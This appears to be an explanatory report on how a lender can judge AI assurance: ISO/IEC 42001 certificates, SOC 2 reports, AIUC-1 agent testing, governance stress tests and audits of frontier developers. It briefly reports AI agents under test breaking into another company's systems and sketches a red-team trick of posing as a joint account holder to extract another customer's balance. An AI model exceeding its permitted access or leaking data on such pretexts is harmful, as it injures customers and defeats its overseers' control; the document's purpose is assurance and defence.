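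A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It selects those its risk assessment calls for, compares them with Annex A to check for omissions, and may add controls of its own. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, with a reason for including or leaving out each control. A supplier that buys its model from another company might leave out a control on preparing training data because it does not train models. The lender should ask for this statement, since two suppliers with identical certificates may have selected quite different controls.

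The certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and examines records to check whether the company does what the documents describe. If the auditor finds a major nonconformity, meaning a failure that affects whether the management system can achieve its purpose, the company must fix it before the certification body issues a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the company needs only an acceptable plan to fix it, so a newly certified company may still have faults that its auditor knows about.

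A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body makes a surveillance visit at least once in each calendar year between the main audits, and must complete a recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance visits need not cover the whole management system, but they do cover the company's internal audits and management reviews, its handling of complaints, and its progress in correcting earlier nonconformities.

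These rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) added 42006, a standard for bodies that certify to 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifying AI management is a new market, so certification bodies' staff need specific competence criteria. BSI, the British standards body, sells both the standard and certification. Certifiers were issuing 42001 certificates before 42006 appeared, so the lender should check which rules its supplier's certifier followed and whether an accreditation body had recognised that certifier for 42001.

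Companies usually publish the certificate, but the detailed audit report goes only to the company. From the certificate, the lender can conclude that a certification body examined a sample of the supplier's records and found that the supplier's management system met ISO/IEC 42001 for the activities listed.

### The scope statement

The phrase "for the activities listed" refers to the certificate's scope statement, which lists the activities, products and sites that the management system covers. The company sets this scope itself under clause 4 of the standard, and may set it narrowly. The lender's supplier could obtain a certificate that covers the AI its own recruiters use but not the customer-service agent, and still advertise itself as "ISO 42001 certified".

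Large companies have certified particular products. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced certification for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Microsoft named Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in its March 2025 announcement. Neither list covered all of the company's AI work. Both companies can extend the scope of their certification at later audits, and an announcement may paraphrase the certificate, so buyers should rely on the current certificate's wording.

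Amazon Bedrock also shows that a product can be in scope when part of what the customer receives is not. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several outside developers, but Amazon's certificate concerns Amazon's management of the service. It is not evidence of how an outside developer chose its training data or decided that a model was ready for release, because that developer has a separate management system.

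The lender should therefore compare the scope statement with its own contract. The certificate may name a parent company when the seller is a subsidiary, or cover an office that doesn't work on the agent. It may cover the supplier only as a user of AI, not as a developer. If the wording is unclear, the lender can ask the certification body, which must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is.

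### SOC 2 reports

System and Organization Controls (SOC) is a family of reports designed by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant judges a company's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the company chooses which of the other four to include. The accountant's opinion gives reasonable assurance, much as under ISAE 3000. The examination produces a report, not a certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

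According to Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits*, a Type 1 report covers the design effectiveness of controls, and a Type 2 report also covers their operating effectiveness. A Type 1 report applies to a single date, and a Type 2 report to a period, usually three months to a year. For example, the supplier requires someone to approve each new version of the agent. For a Type 1 report, the auditor might confirm that the release software blocks unapproved versions. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also test releases from across the period, as the lender's own auditor did with its 59 changes.

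A Type 2 report is much more informative than a certificate because it describes each control, the auditor's test and the result, including any exceptions. An auditor can still give a favourable opinion if the exceptions were too minor to matter or other controls made up for them, so the lender should read the test results as well as the opinion.

The report also contains the company's description of its system, which serves the same purpose as a certificate's scope statement. If the supplier's agent runs on another company's model, the description may "carve out" that company, meaning the auditor has not tested that company's controls. The description may also list controls that customers must carry out themselves, such as removing access for staff who leave. If the lender neglects these, the auditor's opinion gives it much less protection.

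Even within these limits, the auditor judges whether the controls were good enough for the supplier to keep its own commitments to customers. If the supplier promises 99.9% availability for the agent but nothing about the accuracy of its answers, the auditor could give a clean opinion on availability even though the agent misquotes interest rates every day. The lender should find out which of the five categories the report covers and what the supplier promised under each.

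Auditors can already examine AI under the existing criteria. *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, places many AI controls under processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes information completely and accurately. Its suggestions include logging errors in a model's outputs and watching for bias, corrupted training data and "drift", a decline in performance as conditions change. KPMG points out that AI can matter to an examination even when it isn't part of the service, because a company may use it to write software or operate a control. For example, if the supplier uses an AI tool to decide which employees may see borrowers' data, the auditor has to consider whether that tool works.

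The AICPA has proposed making AI more prominent in its SOC 2 criteria. According to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, a draft released in October 2026 has new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (inputs that trick a model into misbehaving), poisoned data, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, and automated decisions. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt it sooner. The AICPA is also consulting on new criteria for the system description, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*.

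The AI additions may change less than the list suggests. Under the existing framework, the company and its auditor consider points of focus when they apply a criterion, but the company doesn't have to satisfy each one. If that remains true, a SOC 2 report from 2028 won't by itself show that the auditor tested any defence against prompt manipulation. The lender would have to look for that control in the report's list of tests.

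The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough to interpret them, mainly customers and likely customers, who usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The quality of the work can vary. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that accounting firms are performing more of these engagements and that the AICPA has told peer reviewers, who check other firms' work, to look for the risks that come with higher volumes. Some compliance reports have allegedly been fabricated, so the lender should at least confirm that the firm that signed the report is licensed.

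The lender may infer from a favourable Type 2 report that the controls described were designed and operated well enough during the stated period to give reasonable assurance that the supplier met its commitments in the chosen categories. From a Type 1 report, it may infer only that the controls were suitably designed on the stated date.

### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose business also includes insurance. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security organisation, argues that older governance frameworks were not designed for agents. Developers can correct an ordinary model's mistake the next time they train the model, but an agent can access data it should not or set off a chain of actions in other systems before anyone notices. At the lender, a chatbot that misstates a repayment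 date might confuse a borrower, while an agent might change the date and trigger a late fee.

The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements such as safeguards against harmful outputs, alerts that refer high-risk outputs to a person, monitoring, and a way for users to give feedback and intervene. The company must also have third parties test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice, bias and deception, and for answers outside the agent's intended purpose.

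The company and its auditor first define which agent they will assess, and they gather evidence. Testers then run technical tests of how the agent behaves, including when they attack it. BSI audits the company's policies, processes and operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The audit firm Sensiba explains that the auditor writes the report and AIUC issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, and AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The lender therefore has reason to ask which version of the standard the auditor applied.

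Quarterly tests give the lender something that neither of the other documents necessarily offers, which is recent evidence of how the agent behaves. How much this is worth depends on the tests. Suppose testers hold 500 conversations with the agent, chosen at random from the kinds that borrowers have, and find no serious error. By the same method as for the lender's 59 changes:

0.994^500 ≈ 0.05

The lender could then rule out an error rate of 0.6% or more with 95% confidence. But if borrowers held 20,000 conversations a month with the agent, up to about 120 could still contain a serious error. The calculation does not apply to adversarial tests, because attackers choose the prompts they think most likely to work. Those tests can show that the agent resisted certain attacks, but they give no error rate for ordinary use and cannot cover methods nobody has tried. If the supplier replaced the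 underlying model the day after a test, the new model could go untested for three months.

In May 2026, Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI for audit and advisory work, announced an AIUC-1 certificate for its Field Agents product. The certificate's scope is clear, but Fieldguide also said the certification validates that its agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work. The assessment supports only the narrower claim that Field Agents met the standard's requirements when the auditor, Schellman, assessed them.

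AIUC also accredits the auditors itself, whereas a separate body, such as ANAB in the United States, accredits most 42001 certifiers. Some firms audit against both standards. Schellman (2026) was the first certifier that ANAB accredited for 42001, and in February 2026 it became the first AIUC-1 auditor. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certificates to STAR, its public registry of security assurance, where buyers can look them up. The lender would still need to ask the supplier for the underlying report to learn which attacks the testers tried.

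In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The combination makes sense because a supplier might leave its customer database open or its agent might give bad advice, and preventing one does not prevent the other. The offering is still in a pilot phase, so nobody can yet judge from experience whether it is comprehensive. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, expects the full launch in early 2027.

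If the supplier's AIUC-1 certificate is current, the lender may infer that an auditor found the agent and the controls around it met the version of AIUC-1 in force at the time. The lender should separately confirm the date of the latest quarterly test.

### Comparing the documents

| Document | What the examiner looks at | How often | Who sees it | What a buyer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management of AI within the stated scope | Full audit every three years, with surveillance at least yearly | Certificate usually public; audit report private | The management system met the standard, judging by the records sampled |
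| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Design of controls over a service | One date | Customers and likely customers, usually in confidence | The controls were suitably designed on that date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Design and operation of those controls | A period, usually 3 to 12 months; many companies renew yearly | Customers and likely customers, usually in confidence | The controls worked well enough over the period for the company to meet its stated commitments |
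| AIUC-1 certificate | A named agent and the controls around it | Certificate lasts 12 months; tests at least every three months | Certificate can be looked up in a public registry | The agent and its controls met the standard when assessed |

The lender learns most by reading the documents together. If the 42001 scope covers the whole company, the SOC 2 description excludes the model's developer, and the AIUC-1 certificate names last year's version of the agent, no examiner has looked at the model that will talk to borrowers. Sensiba notes that a company can reuse some of its 42001 controls for AIUC-1, particularly in governance and data security. This saves the supplier money, but the two certificates may then rest partly on the same evidence.

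### Why a certified company can sell a bad model

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy or maximum rate of harmful answers. Each company sets its own objectives and decides how much risk it will accept. One supplier might withdraw its agent if 1 in 100 answers about repayments was wrong, while another might wait until 10 in 100 were wrong. Both could earn the certificate if they chose their thresholds through the required process, recorded them and monitored the results. An auditor might challenge the second supplier's impact assessment, but not for breaching a numerical limit in the standard.

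The auditor also checks only a sample of the company's work and does not have to run any of its models. If the supplier sells 12 products, the auditor might follow three of them through risk assessment, approval and monitoring, and never review the lender's agent. The rules on certification marks reflect these limits. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not put the mark of a certified management system on a product, or use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

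The certificate also does not prove that a model is lawful. The auditor checks whether the company has a way to identify and meet its legal duties, but a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a management system audit is not a legal compliance audit. Europe's standards bodies have adopted 42001 as a European standard, which Slovenia published in May 2026 as SIST's *Information technology* (2026), but this does not make a certificate proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a company may presume it complies only if it follows a standard that the European Commission has listed for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers.

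Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a practical way to manage AI risks and opportunities across an organisation, rather than to examine the details of specific applications. Standards bodies do not claim that it tests models. Certifiers can argue to their critics that this breadth is an advantage, because a test result may no longer hold once the model changes, whereas a certified company has a process for finding and correcting faults in every version. Clause 10 requires the company to correct a failure, look for the cause, check whether it could happen elsewhere, and later review whether the remedy worked.

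This is a good argument for having such a process, and for preferring a certified supplier when two are otherwise alike. But the auditor has confirmed only that the process exists and worked in the cases sampled, and the certificate doesn't show how many faults the process misses. The lender can learn more by asking the supplier what the agent's last five faults were, who found each one, how long it took to fix and whether other products had the same problem. A supplier with a working process will have these records readily available.

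## How is AI governance stress tested?

Companies stress test their AI governance by putting it under severe but plausible conditions to see whether their controls and decisions hold. Unlike an audit, which checks whether staff carried out the controls over a past period, a stress test examines whether the controls would work in conditions the company has not yet met. The lender's auditor found valid reviews for all 59 changes examined, but no change went badly wrong that year, so the result is little evidence of how staff would cope if one did.

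ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information technology, warns that many organisations have AI policies but fewer have put them into routine practice, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for the risk once a system is in use. An audit can find some of these gaps, but others, such as an emergency number that nobody answers at weekends, may go unnoticed until someone needs the safeguard.

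Stress tests of AI governance take four main forms. In a tabletop exercise, the responsible people talk through how they would handle a hypothetical incident. In a live exercise, testers stage an incident and watch how staff react. Scenario analysis is used to work out how possible futures would affect the company. A reverse stress test starts by assuming the company has failed and works backward to possible causes.

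### A silent update on a Friday evening

Suppose the lender bought the customer-service agent, which now holds 200 conversations an hour, day and night. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the supplier updates the underlying model without telling anyone. The new version sometimes mixes up records, and in 2% of conversations it discloses another customer's data, such as a balance or a missed payment:

200 × 0.02 = 4 disclosures an hour

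If the lender detects the fault after 30 hours and stops the agent at once, there will have been about 120 disclosures, compared with about 24 if it does so after 6 hours. The model is equally faulty in both cases, so the extra 96 disclosures are due to slower detection. Every hour that staff then spend looking for someone authorised to switch the agent off adds another four.

How soon the lender notices depends on its monitoring. Suppose staff read one conversation in 50, chosen at random, and recognise any disclosure they see. They read four conversations an hour, so after 6 hours they have read 24, and after 30 hours 120. The chance that they have seen at least one disclosure is:

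After 6 hours: 1 − 0.98^24 ≈ 38%

After 30 hours: 1 − 0.98^120 ≈ 91%

Reviewers would have to read 149 conversations, or about one in eight, for a 95% chance of detecting the problem within 6 hours. An automatic check that compares the account details in each answer with the customer's own might be cheaper. If the reviewers work only office hours, the agent will have made about 252 disclosures before anyone looks at 9 a.m. on Monday.

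The lender can do these calculations at a desk. The calculations assume that whoever sees a disclosure will understand it and know whom to call, which the lender can test with an exercise.

### Talking through the incident

A facilitator prepares a tabletop exercise by writing the scenario and a series of "injects", pieces of news given to the participants at set points. The participants should be the people who would handle a real incident. At the lender, these include the heads of lending and customer service, the privacy officer, the engineer on call and, ideally, someone from the supplier.

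The facilitator might begin with a complaint, received on a Saturday morning, from a borrower who says the agent mentioned a stranger's arrears. The participants explain what they would do, what information they would need and whom they would call, while an observer records each decision and how long it would take. The facilitator then adds complications, such as a closed supplier helpline and a call from a journalist. The engineer can switch the agent off but thinks this needs permission from the head of lending, who is on a plane. Afterwards the group lists the faults it found and gives each one an owner and a deadline.

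A tabletop exercise takes a few hours and puts no customer at risk. It is good at exposing disagreements about authority. For example, two managers may discover that each expected the other to decide. But participants only describe what they would do. If the head of customer service says that staff would notice a leak within an hour, the exercise can't test whether they would.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used this method for incidents that involve several organisations. In June 2024, its public-private partnership for cyber defence led a four-hour exercise about a security incident in an AI-enabled system. Participants worked through how they would share information and coordinate their response. CISA says about 150 specialists from government, industry and international partners took part in this exercise and a second one, and helped shape its *AI Cybersecurity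 Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook explains how organisations can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do after receiving it.

In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the exercise, Lucas called it valuable and wanted more like it, but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem. Lucas would start with the specific information each party lacks. In the lender's case, the supplier knows it changed the model, the lender knows borrowers are complaining, and neither can explain the leak alone. A useful exercise would therefore test whether the lender can get the supplier's change log on a Saturday.

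### Staging the incident

A live exercise tests whether staff detect a problem and pass it to someone who can act. To avoid leaking real customers' data, the lender's testers would create records for fictional customers and set up a copy of the agent that sometimes discloses them. Testers would then pose as borrowers and talk to this copy, with its conversations passing through the usual monitoring.

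A small control group approves the plan, sets its limits and decides when to stop the exercise. Nobody else knows the date. The testers start the leak, note the time and complain to customer service as a real borrower might. Observers follow the complaint and any alert until someone switches the agent off or time runs out. The control group then tells everyone about the exercise, compares the logs with what people remember, and repeats it once the lender has fixed the faults.

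Banks have tested their defenses against hackers this way for years. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* describes CBEST, a framework in which regulators work with a firm on a simulated cyberattack based on current threats. The attack tests people and processes as well as technology. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's equivalent, usually involves two outside teams. One studies who might attack the bank and how, and the other uses those methods against the bank's live systems. Only a small group at the bank knows about the test, so the defenders react as they would to a real intruder. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the test together, and the bank plans how to fix the weaknesses it exposed.

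Red teaming an AI system can supply the attack for a live exercise. For example, a red team might find that a borrower can get a lender's AI agent to reveal someone else's balance by claiming to be a joint account holder, a trick that might never show up in the lender's ordinary monitoring. If the testers email this finding to the security manager, they have tested only the agent. To test governance as well, they would keep quiet and observe whether an alert went off, who read it and what that person did next.

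Live exercises cost more than discussions and can cause harm themselves. A tester might reach a real customer's record, or an employee might shut down the real agent. Testers who use AI agents as attackers need especially firm limits. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) observed that recent incidents have shown how hard agents can be to control.

### What the observers record

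| Record | What observers note | A possible failure at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time from the first disclosure until someone recognises a data leak, and what alerted them | The complaint waits in a queue until Monday |
| Time to stop | Time from detection to the last disclosure | Staff spend three hours seeking permission, and the agent makes 12 more disclosures |
| Power to switch off | Who had permission, who had the technical access, and whether either was on duty | The engineer has access but no permission |
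| Fallback | What replaced the agent and how many customers it could serve | The supplier has deleted the previous version |
| Notification | When staff first knew, when the privacy officer knew, and when a draft notice to regulators was ready | Nobody can say how many customers the leak affected |

The fallback matters because switching the agent off also harms borrowers. Suppose the lender has 20 phone staff who can each handle six conversations an hour. They could answer 120 of the 200 hourly enquiries, leaving 80 borrowers an hour without an answer, some of whom might miss the chance to reschedule a payment. Managers who first discover this during a real leak may hesitate to stop the agent, whereas an exercise lets them arrange extra staff or suspend late fees in advance.

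Under UK data protection law, an organisation must normally report a personal data breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If a customer-service worker understood the complaint after 8 hours but the privacy officer heard of it after 30, the lender could face an argument about when the 72 hours began, so the observers should record both times.

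### Working forward from possible futures

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) contains a good example of scenario analysis, on how frontier AI could affect cyberattacks on the financial system. The Bank began with three uncertainties: how much further the models improve, how quickly attackers get access to them, and how quickly firms speed up their repairs. It combined these into three scenarios and traced the effects of each.

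In the best case, defenders find and fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, although constant patching strains firms and makes them more dependent on a few AI companies. In the middle case, large firms protect themselves well, but trouble at a shared supplier disrupts many of them at once. In the worst case, known flaws pile up unfixed, and attackers exploit the same flaw at several firms at once.

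The Bank expects much faster and more frequent patching in all three scenarios. As an example of what frontier models can do for defenders, it reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox bugs in one month, about 20 times the usual number. It also warns that AI may "move the bar" for what firms should treat as severe but plausible, so companies may now need to test scenarios they rejected as far-fetched two years ago.

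The lender can apply the same reasoning to its own controls. If each signed review takes two hours, last year's 240 changes took 480 hours to review. If urgent patches raised the number of changes tenfold, the reviews would take 4,800 hours, or roughly three people's full-time work. An audit of last year would find the control operating effectively, but under this scenario the lender would have to hire reviewers, accept delays in fixing known flaws, or let some patches go live without review. The board would do better to choose among these options before the patches arrive.

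### Working backward from ruin

Scenario analysis depends on someone thinking of the right scenario. A reverse stress test reduces this problem by starting from the outcome. The directors define what would end the business, ask what could cause it, then judge which of those causes are plausible and whether any control would stop them. Banks have long used the method to find out what would exhaust their capital.

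Suppose the lender's directors decide that it could not survive disclosing 5,000 customers' data, because its funders would withdraw. If each disclosure concerns a different customer, the fault in the Friday update would take 1,250 hours, or about 52 days, to reach that number. A fault that disclosed a customer's data in every conversation would take 25 hours.

The lender could therefore fail through a small leak that nobody notices for seven weeks or a total failure that nobody stops over a weekend. To prevent the slow leak, it needs to check a large enough sample of conversations regularly. A total failure would be obvious almost immediately, so the lender would mainly need someone on duty with the permission and access to switch the agent off. A company that ran only the 30-hour scenario, with its 120 disclosures, might conclude that a leak would be embarrassing but never fatal.

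### What AI governance borrowed from banking

Banks' capital stress tests are the best-known model for stress testing AI governance. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* explains that the central bank uses stress tests to find out whether banks, insurers and other institutions could withstand severe scenarios such as a financial crisis. In a typical test, the regulator describes a deep recession, and each bank estimates how much it would lose. Suppose a bank has capital equal to 15% of its risk-weighted assets and would lose 6 percentage points in the recession. It would have 9% left and would pass if the regulator's minimum were 7%.

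This method has two strengths that most tests of AI governance lack: an outsider chooses the scenario, and the result is a number that anyone can compare with a minimum. But no single number describes how well a company governs its AI. The lender might detect the leak quickly but have no fallback, and there is no agreed way to weigh fast detection against the missing fallback.

Banking also supplied a template for testing AI systems themselves. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, which called for people independent of a model's developers to validate it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, the lender's validators would examine whether the loan-scoring model's design and data make sense, compare its predictions with the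 loans that went bad, and keep monitoring it as borrowers and markets change. They would do the same for a bought model, even if the supplier kept its code secret.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who have enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. A stress test can show whether they have that standing. If the lender's validator warns that the agent is leaking data and the head of lending keeps it running until Monday, the validator lacks the standing that effective challenge requires.

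SR 26-2 supports AI governance less than its subject suggests. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. They exclude generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new and fast-changing. The guidance would apply to a conventional loan-scoring model but not to the customer-service agent, for which a bank must work out suitable controls itself. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including the excluded kinds.

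### Britain's AI stress tests

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged British regulators to run AI-specific stress tests. Neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority had any for cyber risks or markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee wanted to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems and criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach, Insurance Journal reported in *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

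In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description but agreed that stress tests would be valuable. The Bank would add AI scenarios to its existing cyber and operational tests and use scenario analysis to inform its wider stress testing, but Breeden did not promise a separate AI test. The Bank was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when the agents might all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two severe but plausible scenarios that firms could use in their own exercises, both involving attackers who use new AI technologies.

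The committee published this reply on 16 April alongside responses from the FCA and the Treasury, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In May, the FCA joined the Bank and the Treasury in warning firms that frontier models' cyber abilities already exceed those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost. In a survey by the FCA and the Bank, 88% of the firms that responded expected these abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The two regulators are now consulting on cyber risk guidance that would add no new rules. These steps set out what firms should prepare for but don't test whether they are prepared.

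The Bank of England plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes earlier rounds. In 2022, firms modelled a disruption that corrupted data in a retail payment system. In 2024, providers and users of wholesale financial services supplied data on hypothetical disruptions and discussed their responses in workshops. The 2026 round, on the failure of a cloud provider, is under way, and the Bank will publish its general findings in summer 2027. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank uses the tests to explore weaknesses across the sector.

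The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, reports that the AI scenarios under consideration emphasise attacks on several firms at once and less time to respond. The authorities planned an exercise for December 2026 on how they would coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI.

Work on the market shocks that concerned the committee has progressed less. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank was considering AI turmoil as one option for its next system-wide exercise but had not decided by October. Its current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a wider global shock.

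Most of these plans concern attackers who use AI or markets that AI disrupts. The lender's Friday leak involves neither. The cloud-failure test comes closest because it also involves a supplier, but the faulty agent keeps answering politely, so its failure is harder to notice than a cloud failure. A firm that took part in every British exercise would still have to design its own test of whether it can control the AI it uses.

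### How much a good result is worth

A company that designs its own test can choose a scenario it knows it can handle. The lender, for example, could assume that the leak starts at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, when everyone is at work and the supplier's helpline is open. An outside examiner should choose the scenario, or at least be free to change the time and remove a key person. Industry scenarios also help, because no single company wrote them to suit itself.

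Staff who know the date of an exercise will read the incident plan the night before, and managers may send their best people. Even an unannounced exercise becomes somewhat less useful when repeated, because staff learn to recognise it. If the lender cuts its detection time from 30 hours to 6 in a second run of the same leak, it may have improved its monitoring, or its staff may have remembered what to look for. Testing a different fault, such as an agent that quotes the wrong interest rate, would help to show which.

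No general standard defines what counts as a pass, so it is unclear whether detection within 6 hours is acceptable when it is much better than within 30 but still leaves 24 disclosures. The lender can partly solve this by setting a limit before the exercise, for example that staff must stop any leak within four hours. The Bank of England's "impact tolerance" for payments, a limit on acceptable disruption that it revised after the 2022 test, is a precedent. A limit gives an auditor a criterion to test against, who can then use the exercise as evidence, although a company that sets its own limit can choose a lenient one.

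There is also little public evidence of how companies perform. The Bank publishes themes from its resilience tests but not each firm's results, and CISA's exercises produced advice on sharing information but no record of how well participants coped. KPMG (2026), which sells advice on such risks, reports that over 90% of bank executives believe their firms could cope with a major AI disruption. However, around half had run only one scenario test for this, and more than a quarter had run none.

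A single test is weak support for so much confidence. By the method used for the lender's 59 changes, one successful exercise rules out only failure rates of 95% or more, at 95% confidence. A failed exercise is much more informative, because one unanswered phone shows that the lender's plan has a gap.

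## How far can outsiders examine the companies that build frontier AI?

Outsiders can examine a frontier developer in some depth when the company gives them access, but the company usually sets the scope, supplies the records and can redact the report. During 2026, evaluators worked inside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic and read unpublished records. Their published work deals mostly with how AI models behave and what risks they pose, and much less with how the companies make decisions.

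The lender depends on a frontier AI company because the customer-service agent it bought from a supplier runs on that company's model. The lender can test the agent, read the supplier's certificates and rehearse its response to a leak, but it cannot find out how the model's developer judged the model ready for release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a business built on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

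### Why look beyond the released model?

Brundage and colleagues want third parties to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that auditors should examine the company as a whole. A developer can pass every test of its released model and still use a riskier one internally, or press its safety team to sign off early to meet a launch date. They use the term "abstraction error" for treating a test of one component as a verdict on the entire organisation. To avoid this, auditors would together need to cover digital systems, computing hardware and governance.

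An incident six months later supports the argument. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an audit limited to released products would not have covered it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had already begun to look at internal use. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies.

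The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk. People may deliberately misuse a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks. A model may behave in ways nobody intended, such as pursuing the wrong goal or making errors that harm its user. Thieves may steal the model or its users' data. Interactions between people and AI may also cause harm, as when users become addicted to a chatbot. Tests before release reveal little about addiction, which would show up in months of usage records that only the company holds. For each kind of risk, the auditor would check the company's own claims and compare its conduct with its stated policies, the law and industry best practice.

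Audits would also let buyers reward careful developers. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but both can make the same safety claims. If buyers cannot tell which developer is careful, the careless one has lower costs and loses no sales. However, audits also cost money, and Brundage and colleagues concede that if only responsible companies volunteer for them, those companies could end up at a disadvantage.

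Several of the researchers work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the company behind AIUC-1. They know the work firsthand, and some of their employers would gain if developers bought more of it. In arguing for auditing, the paper is therefore partly promoting their own profession, though it also reports how little outsiders can now verify, which reflects poorly on that profession.

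### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a frontier developer could mean a week of tests or a permanent presence in the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information | Much of what the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
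| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Fewer of the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in the system | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Enough to assess the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions still | Company-wide findings with more confidence than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deception as well as error | Not the company's honesty | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

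Suppose a developer states that no unreleased model can reach the internet during testing without a manager's approval. At AAL-1, an auditor might examine one test environment, try to reach the internet from inside it and fail. The auditor could then report that this environment was closed, assuming the company had described it accurately. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read network records and past approvals, and interview staff about whether managers ever waive the rule. This would provide much better evidence about the company, but the auditor would still depend on the company to hand over all the relevant records.

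An AAL-3 auditor might search for test environments missing from the developer's list, as the lender's auditor searched for AI tools missing from the inventory. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to consider whether the developer had forged the network records or was training a model on undisclosed computers.

Unlike limited and reasonable assurance, the AALs make explicit how far the auditor relies on the company's honesty. The top level, AAL-4, is very demanding for this reason. The lender's auditor could not prove that the inventory was complete, and an AAL-4 auditor would have the same difficulty across a company that may have the motive and skill to hide things. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research and early trials.

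### Sharing secrets safely

Audits above AAL-1 require information that could help a thief or a competitor. Developers and evaluators have four main ways to reduce this risk.

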